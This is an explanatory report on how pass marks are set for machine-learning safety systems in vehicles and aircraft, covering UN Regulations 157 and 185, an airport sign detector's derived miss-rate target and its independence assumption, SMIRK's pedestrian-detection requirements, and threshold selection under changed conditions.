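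RSS also brakes in anticipation of danger, but it always brakes hard. In some simulated cut-ins, this caused the collision. The automated car would have passed safely in front of the other car at a constant speed, but braking put it in the other car's path. The fuzzy model brakes needlessly far more often, though usually gently, and its braking strength was closer to that of real drivers.

The choice of model mattered much less in the other two scenarios. In simulated cut-outs at 60 km/h, the careful driver, RSS and the fuzzy model avoided every collision. At higher speeds, each failed in a few cases because the obstacle appeared too late for anyone to anticipate it.

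The exact counts deserve some caution. Ninety-nine cut-ins is a small sample, and the recordings contain no crashes, so they can't show whether a model sets an impossible standard. The researchers were also judging their own model. Their version of the regulation's careful driver notices a cut-in after 0.72 metres of sideways movement beyond the normal zone, whereas the regulation's own version takes 0.4 seconds. The two match only at a sideways speed of 1.8 m/s. In slower cut-ins the researchers' version reacts later, which may explain some of its nine failures.

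The fuzzy model that became law also differs slightly from the one in the test. Mattas and colleagues set comfortable braking at 3 m/s², but the regulation sets it at 4 m/s². In the example above, this change reduces the distance at which the model starts to brake from about 148 metres to 110.

### How careful is the careful driver?

Olleja and colleagues ran both of the regulation's driver models on 38 more dangerous events, all near-crashes from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each, the driver had braked to avoid a vehicle that cut in. The researchers removed the human braking from the reconstruction and let the models respond instead. With no response, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

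The careful driver crashed in three of the events. It braked in 34, and in 27 of those it braked later than the human had. Its median delay relative to the human was half a second. All three crashes involved a vehicle moving sideways quickly. This fits the calculation above, in which the careful driver needs a larger gap for a faster cut-in because its perception and reaction times stay the same regardless of urgency.

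The fuzzy model never crashed. It braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds over all 38, and in one case it braked for a vehicle two lanes away. Braking this early can make the pass mark too strict. Suppose a car wobbles in its lane, straightens, and then cuts in two seconds later. The fuzzy model may slow down at the wobble, which a sensible person would ignore, and so avoid a crash that no human could have prevented. Under the regulation, an automated car that failed to avoid that crash would be at fault.

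Two thirds of the volunteers in these events were under 35, and the researchers think they were closer to average or somewhat worse drivers than to careful ones. A model of a careful driver should therefore have reacted earlier than they did. The study found near-crashes mainly by looking for sudden manoeuvres, which leaves out drivers who anticipated the danger and slowed gently. That omission probably makes the model look better than it should.

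The annex has no rule for cases where its two models disagree. A manufacturer whose car narrowly fails against the fuzzy model would naturally base its case on the other model.

### For and against a fixed number

A fixed number has the great advantage that anyone can check it. A manufacturer knows what to build, and two approval authorities in different countries should reach the same verdict on the same test. The formula is also harder to game than a short list of tests, because it applies to every combination of speed and distance in the system's operating range, and the authority can choose the combination at the time of the test.

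Publishing the number also lets others criticize it. Mattas and colleagues, and later Olleja and colleagues, were able to program the pass marks, run them on real traffic, and show where they were too lenient. Olleja and colleagues also suggest fixing this by making the model driver's reaction depend on how fast the other vehicle is moving sideways.

The main argument against Regulation 157 is that passing reveals little about how many people will be hurt. Mattas and colleagues distinguish four ways to regulate: set an overall safety target, such as a crash rate; set a target over a fixed group of scenarios, weighted by how often each occurs; specify which collisions the car must avoid; or prescribe how it should drive. Regulation 157 mostly takes the third approach. Its cut-in formula ignores how often drivers cut in at each distance and speed, so it implies no particular crash rate. Mattas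 and colleagues warn that arbitrary requirements could become a "procrustean bed", after the robber in Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit his bed.

Careful drivers differ, and the same driver may avoid a collision on one day and not on another, but a yes-or-no model also ignores this variation. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes estimating the probability that a skilled, attentive driver would avoid each collision. This is more realistic, but someone must then choose two thresholds instead of one: how probable avoidance must be for a collision to count as "preventable", and how likely a situation must be to count as "foreseeable".

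The fixed number seems worth keeping as a minimum for situations as simple as a cut-in, provided regulators correct it when evidence shows it is too lenient. It is much less suitable for a driverless taxi in a city, because testing the taxi would require a model driver for school buses, hand signals, flooded roads and everything else on the list.

### The 2026 regulation: a safety case

The UN takes a different approach to driverless vehicles. On 24 June 2026, its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for them, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle, and it covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs,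 2026). The other text, a Global Technical Regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Regulation 157 entered into force seven months after its adoption. On the same timetable, Regulation 185 would take effect in January 2027.

Manufacturers must use a safety case to show that their system does not pose an unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the January draft by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market, used in place of a single performance metric. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict test methods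 and pass/fail criteria.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the evidence comes from simulation, track tests and real roads, and manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting after release. A draft guidance document explains the requirements, including how to judge whether a simulation is credible, but GlobalAutoRegs notes that it adds no obligations.

The required level therefore depends on judgement. A manufacturer has to choose measures of risk, propose acceptance thresholds for them and argue that meeting the thresholds makes the risk reasonable. The authority has to decide whether the argument holds. The manufacturer could use crash-rate benchmarks, a model driver or both. The EU AI Act requires a similar judgement when it demands "appropriate" accuracy.

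Regulation 157 contains an early version of this approach. Besides passing the tests, a manufacturer must show that its system does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Comparing with manually driven vehicles in general is less strict than the definition of unreasonable risk, which refers to competent and careful driving. The regulation also suggests that assessors could set minimum values for test coverage, but it does not specify any.

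A safety case can address situations that no regulator thought to list, and the authority can ask about them. But if neither the company nor the assessor thinks of a stopped school bus, for example, the authority may accept a persuasive safety case that omits it, and the first evidence of the gap will come from monitoring after release. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

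Under Regulation 157, manufacturers keep their confidential safety analysis and let the authority inspect it. If safety cases are handled the same way under Regulation 185, outside researchers will not be able to test a company's chosen pass mark against real cut-ins and report, for example, that it fails in 14 of 99.

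## Deriving a detection target for an aircraft braking system

Most of the figures in Regulation 157 came from observing drivers and from what brakes can do. Aviation engineers usually start instead from the harm a failure could cause. They decide how often the failure may happen, divide that allowance among the parts of the aircraft, and require each part to stay within its share. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) applies this approach to a neural network that recognises no-entry signs at airports and concludes that the network must miss a sign in no more than 10% of images.

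Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, sets out every step, so readers can check where the 10% comes from. The figure depends heavily on treating successive video images as independent, which they are not.

### From a minor failure to one missed sign in 5,000

A camera on the front of the aircraft films the path ahead during taxiing, and the network looks for signs marking areas that aircraft must not enter. If it finds one, the system warns the crew. The full design can also brake automatically, but Pai considers only the warning.

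Pilots should see these signs themselves, so the warning is a backup in case they are distracted. The safety assessment therefore rates a missing or false warning as "minor", the class for failures that slightly reduce safety margins or slightly increase the crew's workload. American guidance allows a minor failure once per 1,000 flight hours, or 10<sup>−3</sup> per hour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) gives the limit for catastrophic failures of large aircraft as 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating that limit through flying alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 19 years of the world's commercial air traffic, even if each of the roughly 40 million flights a year that the paper reports lasted four hours.

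The severity class depends on the system's job. *Runway Sign Classifier (RSC) System*, an earlier case study from the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics in Munich, rates a system that only announces signs as "minor". It places a version that also makes emergency stops one class higher, in "major", and a version for aircraft without pilots in the top two classes. The minor rating assumes that pilots keep looking out for signs. If they come to rely on the system, a missed sign becomes more dangerous than the rating suggests.

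The next step uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its possible causes and gives each a probability. In Pai's tree, a wrong or missing warning can come from faulty hardware, the cockpit warning system, the braking controller or the sign detector. The tree leaves out errors in ordinary software, because aviation engineers do not normally give software a failure probability. Instead, they follow stricter development procedures for software whose failure would be more dangerous.

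Pai makes an exception for the network. It always gives the same answer to the same image, so its errors are not random, but the images it receives vary. Its failure probability is the probability that it receives an image it gets wrong. That probability depends on how often each kind of image occurs in operation, so it could change at an airport with different weather or more worn signs.

The allowance of 10<sup>−3</sup> per hour comes to 4 × 10<sup>−3</sup> over a four-hour flight. Missed signs may account for a tenth of that, or 4 × 10<sup>−4</sup> per flight. Assuming an aircraft meets two no-entry signs per flight, the system may miss each one with a probability of 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, or one sign in 5,000. Pai states this as a rate per taxi operation, which fits if the aircraft meets one sign before take-off and one after landing.

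These allowances come from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), which studied an earlier version of the same system. Pai keeps them so that readers can compare the two studies, and points out that other allowances would change the final numbers but not the method.

### Six detections out of twelve

The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 m/s. It covers about 46 metres during the pilot's assumed reaction time of 3 seconds, and another 20 metres while braking at 6 m/s². The system has to recognise signs from up to 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for recognition. The network processes 12 images in that time, so about one every tenth of a second. At half the deceleration, the aircraft would need 86 metres to stop from the moment a sign is recognised, leaving no time to process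 even one image.

The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order, so it overlooks the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more. The 6 is a decision threshold. To get an acceptance threshold for the network, Pai assumes that it misses the sign in each image with the same probability *p*, independently of the other images. The probability of overlooking the sign is then

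P(overlooked) = Σ (12 choose *i*) × *p*<sup>*i*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>12 − *i*</sup>, summed over *i* = 7 to 12

Each term is the probability of exactly *i* misses. For *p* = 0.1, the sum is 5.0 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, or one sign in 20,000, which is a quarter of the allowance. The sum reaches the allowance of 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> at *p* ≈ 0.124. Pai therefore requires a true miss rate of at most 0.124. To leave a margin, Pai also requires a miss rate in testing of at most 0.1, which is a recall of at least 90%.

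The vote among 12 images makes up for a network that misses one sign in ten, which would otherwise be a poor rate for an aircraft. Because of the vote, even a target 100 times stricter would only halve the permitted miss rate, from 12.4% to 6.2%. This should make an engineer suspicious, because almost all of the safety comes from the independence of the images and very little from the quality of the network.

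### Where 26,393 test samples come from

A test gives only an estimate of the true miss rate. To work out how many samples the test needs, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray from the true value:

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error in the estimate, and δ is the largest acceptable probability of a larger error. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001. These values require 26,393 samples. If the network misses 10% of them, its true miss rate is very probably below 11.2%. At a miss rate of 11.2%, the formula for 12 images gives one overlooked sign in about 9,500.

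Hoeffding's inequality holds however the errors are distributed, so it requires more samples than necessary. Pai mentions a normal approximation as an alternative, which would reduce the number to about 6,800.

Both methods require independent samples. If developers use all 12 images from each approach to a sign, they can collect 26,393 images from only 2,200 approaches, but these count as far fewer independent samples. They could instead take one image from each of 26,393 approaches. That would satisfy the inequality, but they could not tell from the test whether misses within an approach tend to occur together.

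### A looser target for the same system

Dmitriev and colleagues had arrived at a maximum miss rate of 0.19 per image and a confirmation threshold of 5 detections out of 12. According to Pai, they used the Poisson distribution with little justification, though they acknowledged that the binomial distribution used above is more precise.

The binomial formula does not support their pair of numbers. With 5 detections needed and a miss rate of 0.19, the system would overlook one sign in about 2,500, twice the allowance. The highest miss rate that meets the target with 5 detections is 0.172. (The failure rate is almost exactly the 4 × 10<sup>−4</sup> allowed per flight before the division by two signs, but this may be a coincidence.)

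A network that misses the sign in 15% of images would therefore pass under the 2024 threshold and fail under the 2025 one, for the same aircraft and the same safety objective. Pai's numbers have much better support, but they don't follow from the objective either. Only the target of one overlooked sign in 5,000 comes from the fault tree. With 5 detections instead of 6, the 15% network would pass under the same method, and 0.1 is just a round number below the limit.

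Pai also limits the share of misses in each set of 12 images to 0.187, which allows two misses, although the confirmation rule tolerates six. The limit is the average number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by 12. It is unclear how a tester should use it, because a network that misses exactly 10% of images would exceed it in 11% of approaches.

### When the images fail together

Images taken a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, as neighbouring frames in nuScenes do, so if low sun washes out a sign in one image, it will probably wash it out in the next. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) criticises the same assumption in software that tracks vehicles from image to image, and describes detections at nearby moments as "highly correlated".

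How strongly errors are correlated depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), which deals with automated driving, compares two reasons why a system might misjudge another car's position. Errors caused by rain or snow can be independent from one image to the next, because the drops and flakes keep moving. Errors caused by the other car's reflective surface recur in every image. At an airport, a faded sign or a dirty lens would presumably also cause errors that recur from image to image.

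Even a little correlation makes a large difference. In every row of the table, the network misses 10% of images on average. The two middle rows use a beta-binomial model, in which the miss rate varies from one approach to the next.

| Relationship between the 12 images | Signs overlooked | Compared with the target of 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 20,000 | A quarter of the allowance |
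| Correlation of 0.01 | 1 in 5,500 | Just within the allowance |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 1 in 120 | About 40 times too many |
| All 12 succeed or fail together | 1 in 10 | 500 times too many |

A correlation of about 0.01 would use up the margin that Pai leaves. At a correlation of 0.1, the miss rate per image would have to be below 0.9%, rather than 12.4%, to meet the target. Nobody has published the correlation for this system, but 0.1 seems low for images of the same sign in the same light.

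A test on individual images would give the same result, 90% recall, for every row of the table. It could also fail a network that never overlooks a sign. Suppose a network misses the sign in the first five images of every approach, because the sign is still too small, and detects it in the remaining seven. It would miss the sign in 42% of images and fail the test badly.

### Does it matter only for verification?

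Pai concedes that the images are correlated, so the binomial model's assumption of independence is false, but replies that the model serves only to set the requirement. Developers must verify the finished system on realistic, correlated image sequences and may not rely on the model to show that the system is safe.

This is partly right. Pai's requirements include the original target of fewer than 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> overlooked signs per taxi operation. A system whose misses occur together would fail that requirement in a large enough test with real sequences, whatever its recall on single images. Engineers also often use a simplified model to set a first design goal, and 90% recall is a reasonable first goal.

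But Pai also makes a stronger claim, that the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction" and represent the tolerable worst case. Pai argues that random errors lie between perfect performance and constant failure, so any system that meets the requirements will be safe enough. This is false for the 10% miss rate. As the last row of the table shows, a network can meet it exactly and still overlook 500 times as many signs as the objective allows. Independent errors are close to the best case for a given miss rate, since the usual kind of correlation only increases the number of overlooked signs.

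Setting a requirement and verifying it are also hard to separate in practice. A supplier given a requirement of 90% recall will test for 90% recall, probably on a shuffled set of images that no longer shows which came from the same approach. A supplier that passed this test would have met the requirement, and the aircraft manufacturer might reasonably believe that the safety objective had therefore been met.

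A better requirement would account for correlation between misses from the start. Developers could film a few thousand approaches, measure that correlation, and use it to calculate the permitted miss rate. Pai proposes something similar for future work, using beta distributions to express uncertainty about the performance figures.

### Testing the target directly

Developers can also skip the miss rate per image and count overlooked signs. For a target of 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, the zero-failure bound is 14,978 independent approaches without an overlooked sign, and a plan that allows one failure needs about 23,700 approaches. Both numbers are lower than the 26,393 independent samples that Pai requires for the miss rate per image, so anyone who had filmed 26,393 separate approaches could run the whole system on them and test the target itself.

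At two signs per flight, 15,000 approaches would take 7,500 flights. Airlines could record the approaches during normal operations with the warning switched off, so the test would be slow but practical. The approaches must cover many different signs, because a thousand passes by one clean sign would show little about the others.

As with the braking car, a good system could easily fail this test. A system that overlooks one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the allowed rate, has a 53% chance of overlooking at least one in the test.

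Direct testing is feasible here because the failure is minor. Testing against a target 100 times stricter would take 1.5 million approaches. Developers of more critical systems will therefore be more tempted to rely on a calculation from single images, although a hidden correlation would do more harm in those systems.

### False alarms and look-alike signs

Pai considers only approaches where a no-entry sign is present and assumes that the scene contains no other sign or object that the network could mistake for one, so false alarms cannot occur. But the fault tree sets a single allowance for all malfunctions of the sign detector, including false alarms, and Pai assigns all of it to missed signs. Pai leaves false alarms to future work and acknowledges that the current requirements are therefore too optimistic.

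As with any decision threshold, lowering the number of detections needed trades missed signs for false alarms. Suppose the network mistakes a certain look-alike for a no-entry sign in 30% of images (an invented figure), again with independent images:

| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest miss rate that meets the target | Look-alikes that trigger a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.2% | 28% |
| 6 | 12.4% | 12% |
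| 7 | 8.3% | 4% |

On this measure, the earlier study's threshold of 5 is much worse than 6, but neither study's target for missed signs reflects the difference. Aircraft also pass many signs that are not no-entry signs. If an aircraft passed 20 of these per flight, the system could mistake only one in 50,000 for no-entry signs without exceeding 4 × 10<sup>−4</sup> false alarms per flight, and that would leave no allowance for missed signs. False warnings may make pilots brake without reason, and pilots who hear many may start to ignore real ones.

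### What regulators expect

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the most detailed official advice on such targets in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024), which covers systems that assist people or work with them. The guidance sets no numerical miss rate. Where a developer needs a quantitative safety assessment, the performance metrics should give a "conservative estimation" of how often the machine-learning part fails. Developers should also add margins for the difference in performance between the development data and actual use.

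EASA outlines a nine-step example that resembles Pai's derivation. Developers define the possible failures, choose metrics and provisional thresholds, convert the metrics into failure probabilities, add margins, and work out how later processing, such as a vote among images, changes the result. They also look for conditions in which errors are unusually common, which could reveal problems with faded signs and low sun that an average miss rate hides. EASA admits in a footnote that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

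A calculation that treats correlated images as independent would not be conservative. EASA warns of a similar problem with duplicate components installed for reliability, and tells developers to check that the components' errors are uncorrelated. A vote among 12 images also relies on duplication, with one network run 12 times, so it needs the same check.

The guidance is not binding. EASA has since responded to the EU AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes the agency as still moving towards such requirements in September 2026.

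The industry's own standard is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have run a joint committee on machine learning (G-34 at SAE, WG-114 at EUROCAE) since 2019. Its standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was due in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026, so no one has to comply with it yet. Pai writes that parts of the paper have informed the committee's work.

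According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the draft would have developers define requirements for the machine-learning part, control data quality, verify the trained model, and check that it performs equally well once installed in the aircraft's computers. The first edition applies only to the two lower of four assurance levels, C and D, which correspond to major and minor failures. The committee could not agree on guidance for more dangerous failures, and EASA will not initially accept machine learning at the two higher levels either.

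The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objects that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. It wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error and the statistical confidence in its output, and then to show that the installed system meets them. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has already agreed with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. That system is also at level D, and the pilot makes the decision.

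If the FAA's view prevails, developers of a sign detector would have to measure its errors on the installed system, preferably over whole approaches. A worked example of such a test might appear in the committee's accompanying document on use cases, which has a target date of June 2027.

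## Road object detectors: borrowed targets and changed conditions

The target for the aircraft sign detector started from a limit on how often the warning may fail. The developers of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians, instead took most of their targets from earlier research. A detector that meets even a sound target in dry weather may not meet it in rain. A 2026 study of car detection tested this.

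### SMIRK's requirements

SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, runs only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published its code, its images and a complete safety case, and believe they were the first to do so for a machine-learning part of a driver-assistance system. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, part of what the developers call the safety cage, discards detections that differ too much from the training images, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. The operational design domain is deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

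The system easily met two of its six numerical requirements, which were to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm and to process at least 10 images per second. These are the other four, with the results on images set aside for independent testing:

| Requirement | Limit | Without the cage | With the cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
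| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK with the cage does not meet all four requirements as written, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it does. One requirement is that the system misses a pedestrian at most once in 99% of five-image sequences, so it may miss more than once in only 1% of them. In their results table, they raise this limit to 3% without explaining why. Without the cage, SMIRK meets the written requirement but makes twice the permitted number of false detections, so neither version meets all four.

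The accuracy figure divides the number of pedestrians found by the total number of images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would score only 96.3%. If half the images had contained no pedestrians, a perfect detector would have failed to meet the accuracy target.

### Where the numbers came from

The 93% comes from *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a University of York guide that Borg and colleagues followed. The guide gives the figure only as part of an example requirement and does not derive it. The example draws on *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), a study by Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues of a self-driving car approaching a British pedestrian crossing, but the 93% does not appear in that study.

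Borg and colleagues say they validated the figure in a feasibility analysis and in system tests. But in all 25 main system tests with a pedestrian, the detector found the pedestrian in the first possible image. The tests therefore couldn't show whether a car that misses 7% of pedestrians would be safe.

The limits of 7% for misses and 0.1% for false detections were "inspired by" a 2019 paper by Henriksson, Berger and colleagues. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* proposes seven metrics for comparing programs like the safety cage, with reference points of 5% and 95%. The 7% limit may just be 100% minus 93%.

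Gauerhof and colleagues give reasons for their numbers, but some no longer hold for SMIRK. They allow one miss in five images because their camera takes 30 images per second and the next component ignores changes that last only one image. SMIRK processes 10 images per second, so the same rule lets a pedestrian go undetected for three times as long. They justify their distance of 50 metres as what a car needs to stop comfortably from 60 km/h, losing 20 km/h per second. At that rate, the car would stop in 25 metres. It would travel 50 metres if it didn't brake during the three seconds it needs to stop, so the figure may be a slip, although the extra distance usefully allows for reaction time.

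The four-second trigger also came from an earlier system, but Borg and colleagues checked it against braking distances at different speeds, which makes it the best supported of the borrowed numbers.

The AMLAS guidance recommends basing acceptance criteria on an existing system, safety standards or the views of people who know the setting. It also warns that model metrics don't measure risk directly. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph, for example, is less dangerous than misreading it as 70 mph, but both count as one error.

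### The pedestrians SMIRK missed

Borg and colleagues also report results for separate slices of the data. The system with the cage missed 22% of "occluded" pedestrians, which in this study means those partly outside the camera's view. That is three times the overall limit, but these pedestrians appeared in only 0.5% of the images. Borg and colleagues describe occlusion as a known difficulty and recorded the problem in a log of erroneous behaviour. The simulated road had no objects to hide behind, so the tests did not cover pedestrians stepping out from behind obstacles such as parked vans.

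The detector also missed many children, but almost always at more than 80 metres, which Borg and colleagues treat as outside the operational design domain. This is mostly reasonable, because a car at 70 km/h is 78 metres from a stationary pedestrian when the four-second trigger activates, although it would be 94 metres from a child running towards it at 15 km/h. Borg and colleagues then checked the requirements separately for children, whom they call the most troublesome slice, and found that the system missed only 0.81% of them within 50 metres.

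Their tables suggest that the system did worse on another slice, the images showing a male road worker within 50 metres. He is one of three pedestrian figures in the independent test images, along with a woman in business clothes and a child. The cage discarded 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the road worker. Each figure followed the same scripted routes, so about 29,000 images show the worker at that distance. The system missed him in nearly 9% of these, which exceeds the 7% limit.

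The training images included no road workers, so the cage probably rejected the worker because his clothes were unfamiliar. A cage that rejects whatever looks new can't easily distinguish a traffic cone from a person dressed in a new way. Once the cage has classed an object as an anomaly, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter. The car braked for the worker in all eight system tests that included him, but these tests covered only four scenarios, each run a second time with slightly different values, which is too few to rule out a failure of this size.

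### Twenty-five tests for 2,430 combinations

For the system tests, Borg and colleagues divided six factors into classes, such as six pedestrian figures and five walking directions. This gives 2,430 combinations, from which they chose 25 scenarios that they say cover every pair of classes. In another 13 scenarios, chosen from 324 combinations, spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids moved across the road, and the car braked for none of them.

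Twenty-five scenarios can't cover every pair, because six figures and five directions already make 30 pairs. The published list contains 21 of these. Only one scenario has a pedestrian moving straight towards the car, and there the car hit her at almost its full speed of 16 m/s.

This still counted as a pass, because the car only had to start braking, not avoid the pedestrian. It started to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios and hit the pedestrian in two. The woman ran towards the car from only 20 metres away, so a collision may have been unavoidable. But the car had about a second to brake and lost only 0.01 m/s, far less than it would have under full braking. Borg and colleagues note that it barely slowed but don't explain why.

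### Can expert review make up for a weak threshold?

Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, propose a method for building safety cases and try it on a driverless regional train. Developers list the known weaknesses of AI systems, such as a lack of robustness, and write requirements for each that have a yes-or-no answer. This often means setting a threshold for a metric, but some weaknesses, such as a poorly chosen model design, are hard to express as a number. Schnitzer and colleagues also warn that fixed thresholds for one component can create "a false sense of confidence", since the component's effect on the safety of the whole system may be unclear. They recommend that experts in safety, AI and the application judge the evidence together and document why it is adequate.

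SMIRK went through a review of this kind, in which reviewers from the partner organisations inspected the requirements and added a rule that the system must recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance. This useful rule is the one that the road worker's results call into question. But the safety case still uses 3% where the requirement says 1%. Review is useful for finding missing requirements, but someone also has to recalculate the results.

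Expert review may also need its own threshold. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that a design choice could pass once "at least n independent experts" have approved it, with *n* depending on how critical the application is.

### Choosing a decision threshold with a guarantee

SMIRK's developers chose a decision threshold that kept false detections to 0.1% on their development data, but the rate doubled on the independent test images. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) is a method for choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee for new data of the same kind.

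Patel and Jung apply it to their laser-scan detector, which consists of four separately trained networks. At least three networks must find a car for it to count as detected. One measure of uncertainty is how much the networks disagree about the car's position and size, and another is how low their confidence is. The system rejects detections above an uncertainty threshold.

Patel and Jung measure performance by the false acceptance proportion. They calculate the share of accepted detections in each frame that are wrong, then average it over the frames. Suppose the system accepts five correct detections in one frame, three correct and one wrong in the next, and none in a third. The shares are 0%, 25% and 0%, because a frame with no accepted detections counts as having no errors, and the average is 8.3%.

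Learn then Test then works as follows:

1. Developers list candidate thresholds in advance, starting with the strictest, which accepts the fewest detections.
2. For each candidate, they assume that the true false acceptance proportion is above the limit, and calculate an upper bound on the probability of results at least as good as those observed.
3. The candidate passes if this probability is at most 5%. They go through the list in order and stop at the first failure.
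4. They use the last candidate that passed.

The chance of choosing a threshold that breaks the limit is at most 5%, however many candidates there are. The procedure can choose such a threshold only if the first bad candidate on the list passes its test, which has a probability of at most 5%. If developers tested 100 candidates without a fixed order, a simple correction would require each to pass at the 0.05% level instead.

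With a limit of 1% and 2,000 independent frames, a candidate with a measured proportion of 0.5% passes and one with 0.6% fails. If no frame contains an accepted wrong detection, the calculation reduces to the zero-failure bound, and 299 frames are enough.

The guarantee requires the frames to be independent and to come from the same distribution as the frames the detector will later process. A threshold chosen using clear-weather frames therefore has no guarantee in rain.

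### From near to far, from clear to rain

To test such changes, Patel and Jung chose a threshold in one condition and applied it unchanged in another. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance proportion in the new condition. The target holds there if the whole interval is within the limit, and fails if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

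They set limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% before seeing any results, and added 5% and 10% for exploration. They did not derive any of these from a tolerable accident rate, and left that step to the vehicle manufacturer.

The data came from nuScenes and KITTI, another public driving dataset. Patel and Jung divided the recordings at random five times into parts for choosing and testing thresholds. Counting every frame as independent, they found:

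- At a limit of 1%, a threshold chosen on nuScenes failed on KITTI in all five divisions. A threshold moved from near to far cars failed in one division on KITTI, and one moved from far to near cars failed in three on nuScenes. None failed after a change of weather.
- At a limit of 10%, thresholds moved from near to far cars, or from clear weather to rain, failed in at least four of the five divisions for at least one measure of uncertainty. In the opposite directions they always held.
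- At 0.1% and 0.01%, there were too few frames to choose a threshold at all.

The change between datasets is a less realistic test than the others because each dataset had its own separately trained detector, so Patel and Jung applied one detector's number to another. They include it as a comparison, since the datasets also differ in sensors, location and traffic.

### Why the usual score missed the failure in rain

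Researchers often summarise an uncertainty measure by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 1 means the measure separates wrong detections from correct ones perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Change | AUROC | Share of all detections that were wrong |
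|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

AUROC fell for distant cars but rose slightly in rain, even though the false acceptance proportion in rain went from 9% to 17% at a threshold chosen to meet the 10% limit.

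This is possible because AUROC doesn't depend on the share of detections that are wrong. Suppose a threshold accepts 60% of correct detections and 10% of wrong ones in both clear weather and rain (invented figures). In clear weather, 670 of 1,000 detections are correct and 330 are wrong. The threshold accepts 402 correct and 33 wrong ones, so 7.6% of accepted detections are wrong. In rain, 580 are correct and 420 are wrong. The threshold accepts 348 correct and 42 wrong ones, so the share rises to 10.8%, which exceeds the 10% limit even though the uncertainty measure works as well as before.

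The way errors were spread over frames made the result worse. A wrong detection makes up 100% of a frame's accepted detections if it is the only one, but 10% if nine correct ones are accepted with it. In rain, the overall share of wrong detections among those accepted rose from 12% to 17%, and the false acceptance proportion rose more. Rain may not have caused the whole increase, because the rainy scenes also differed in location and traffic.

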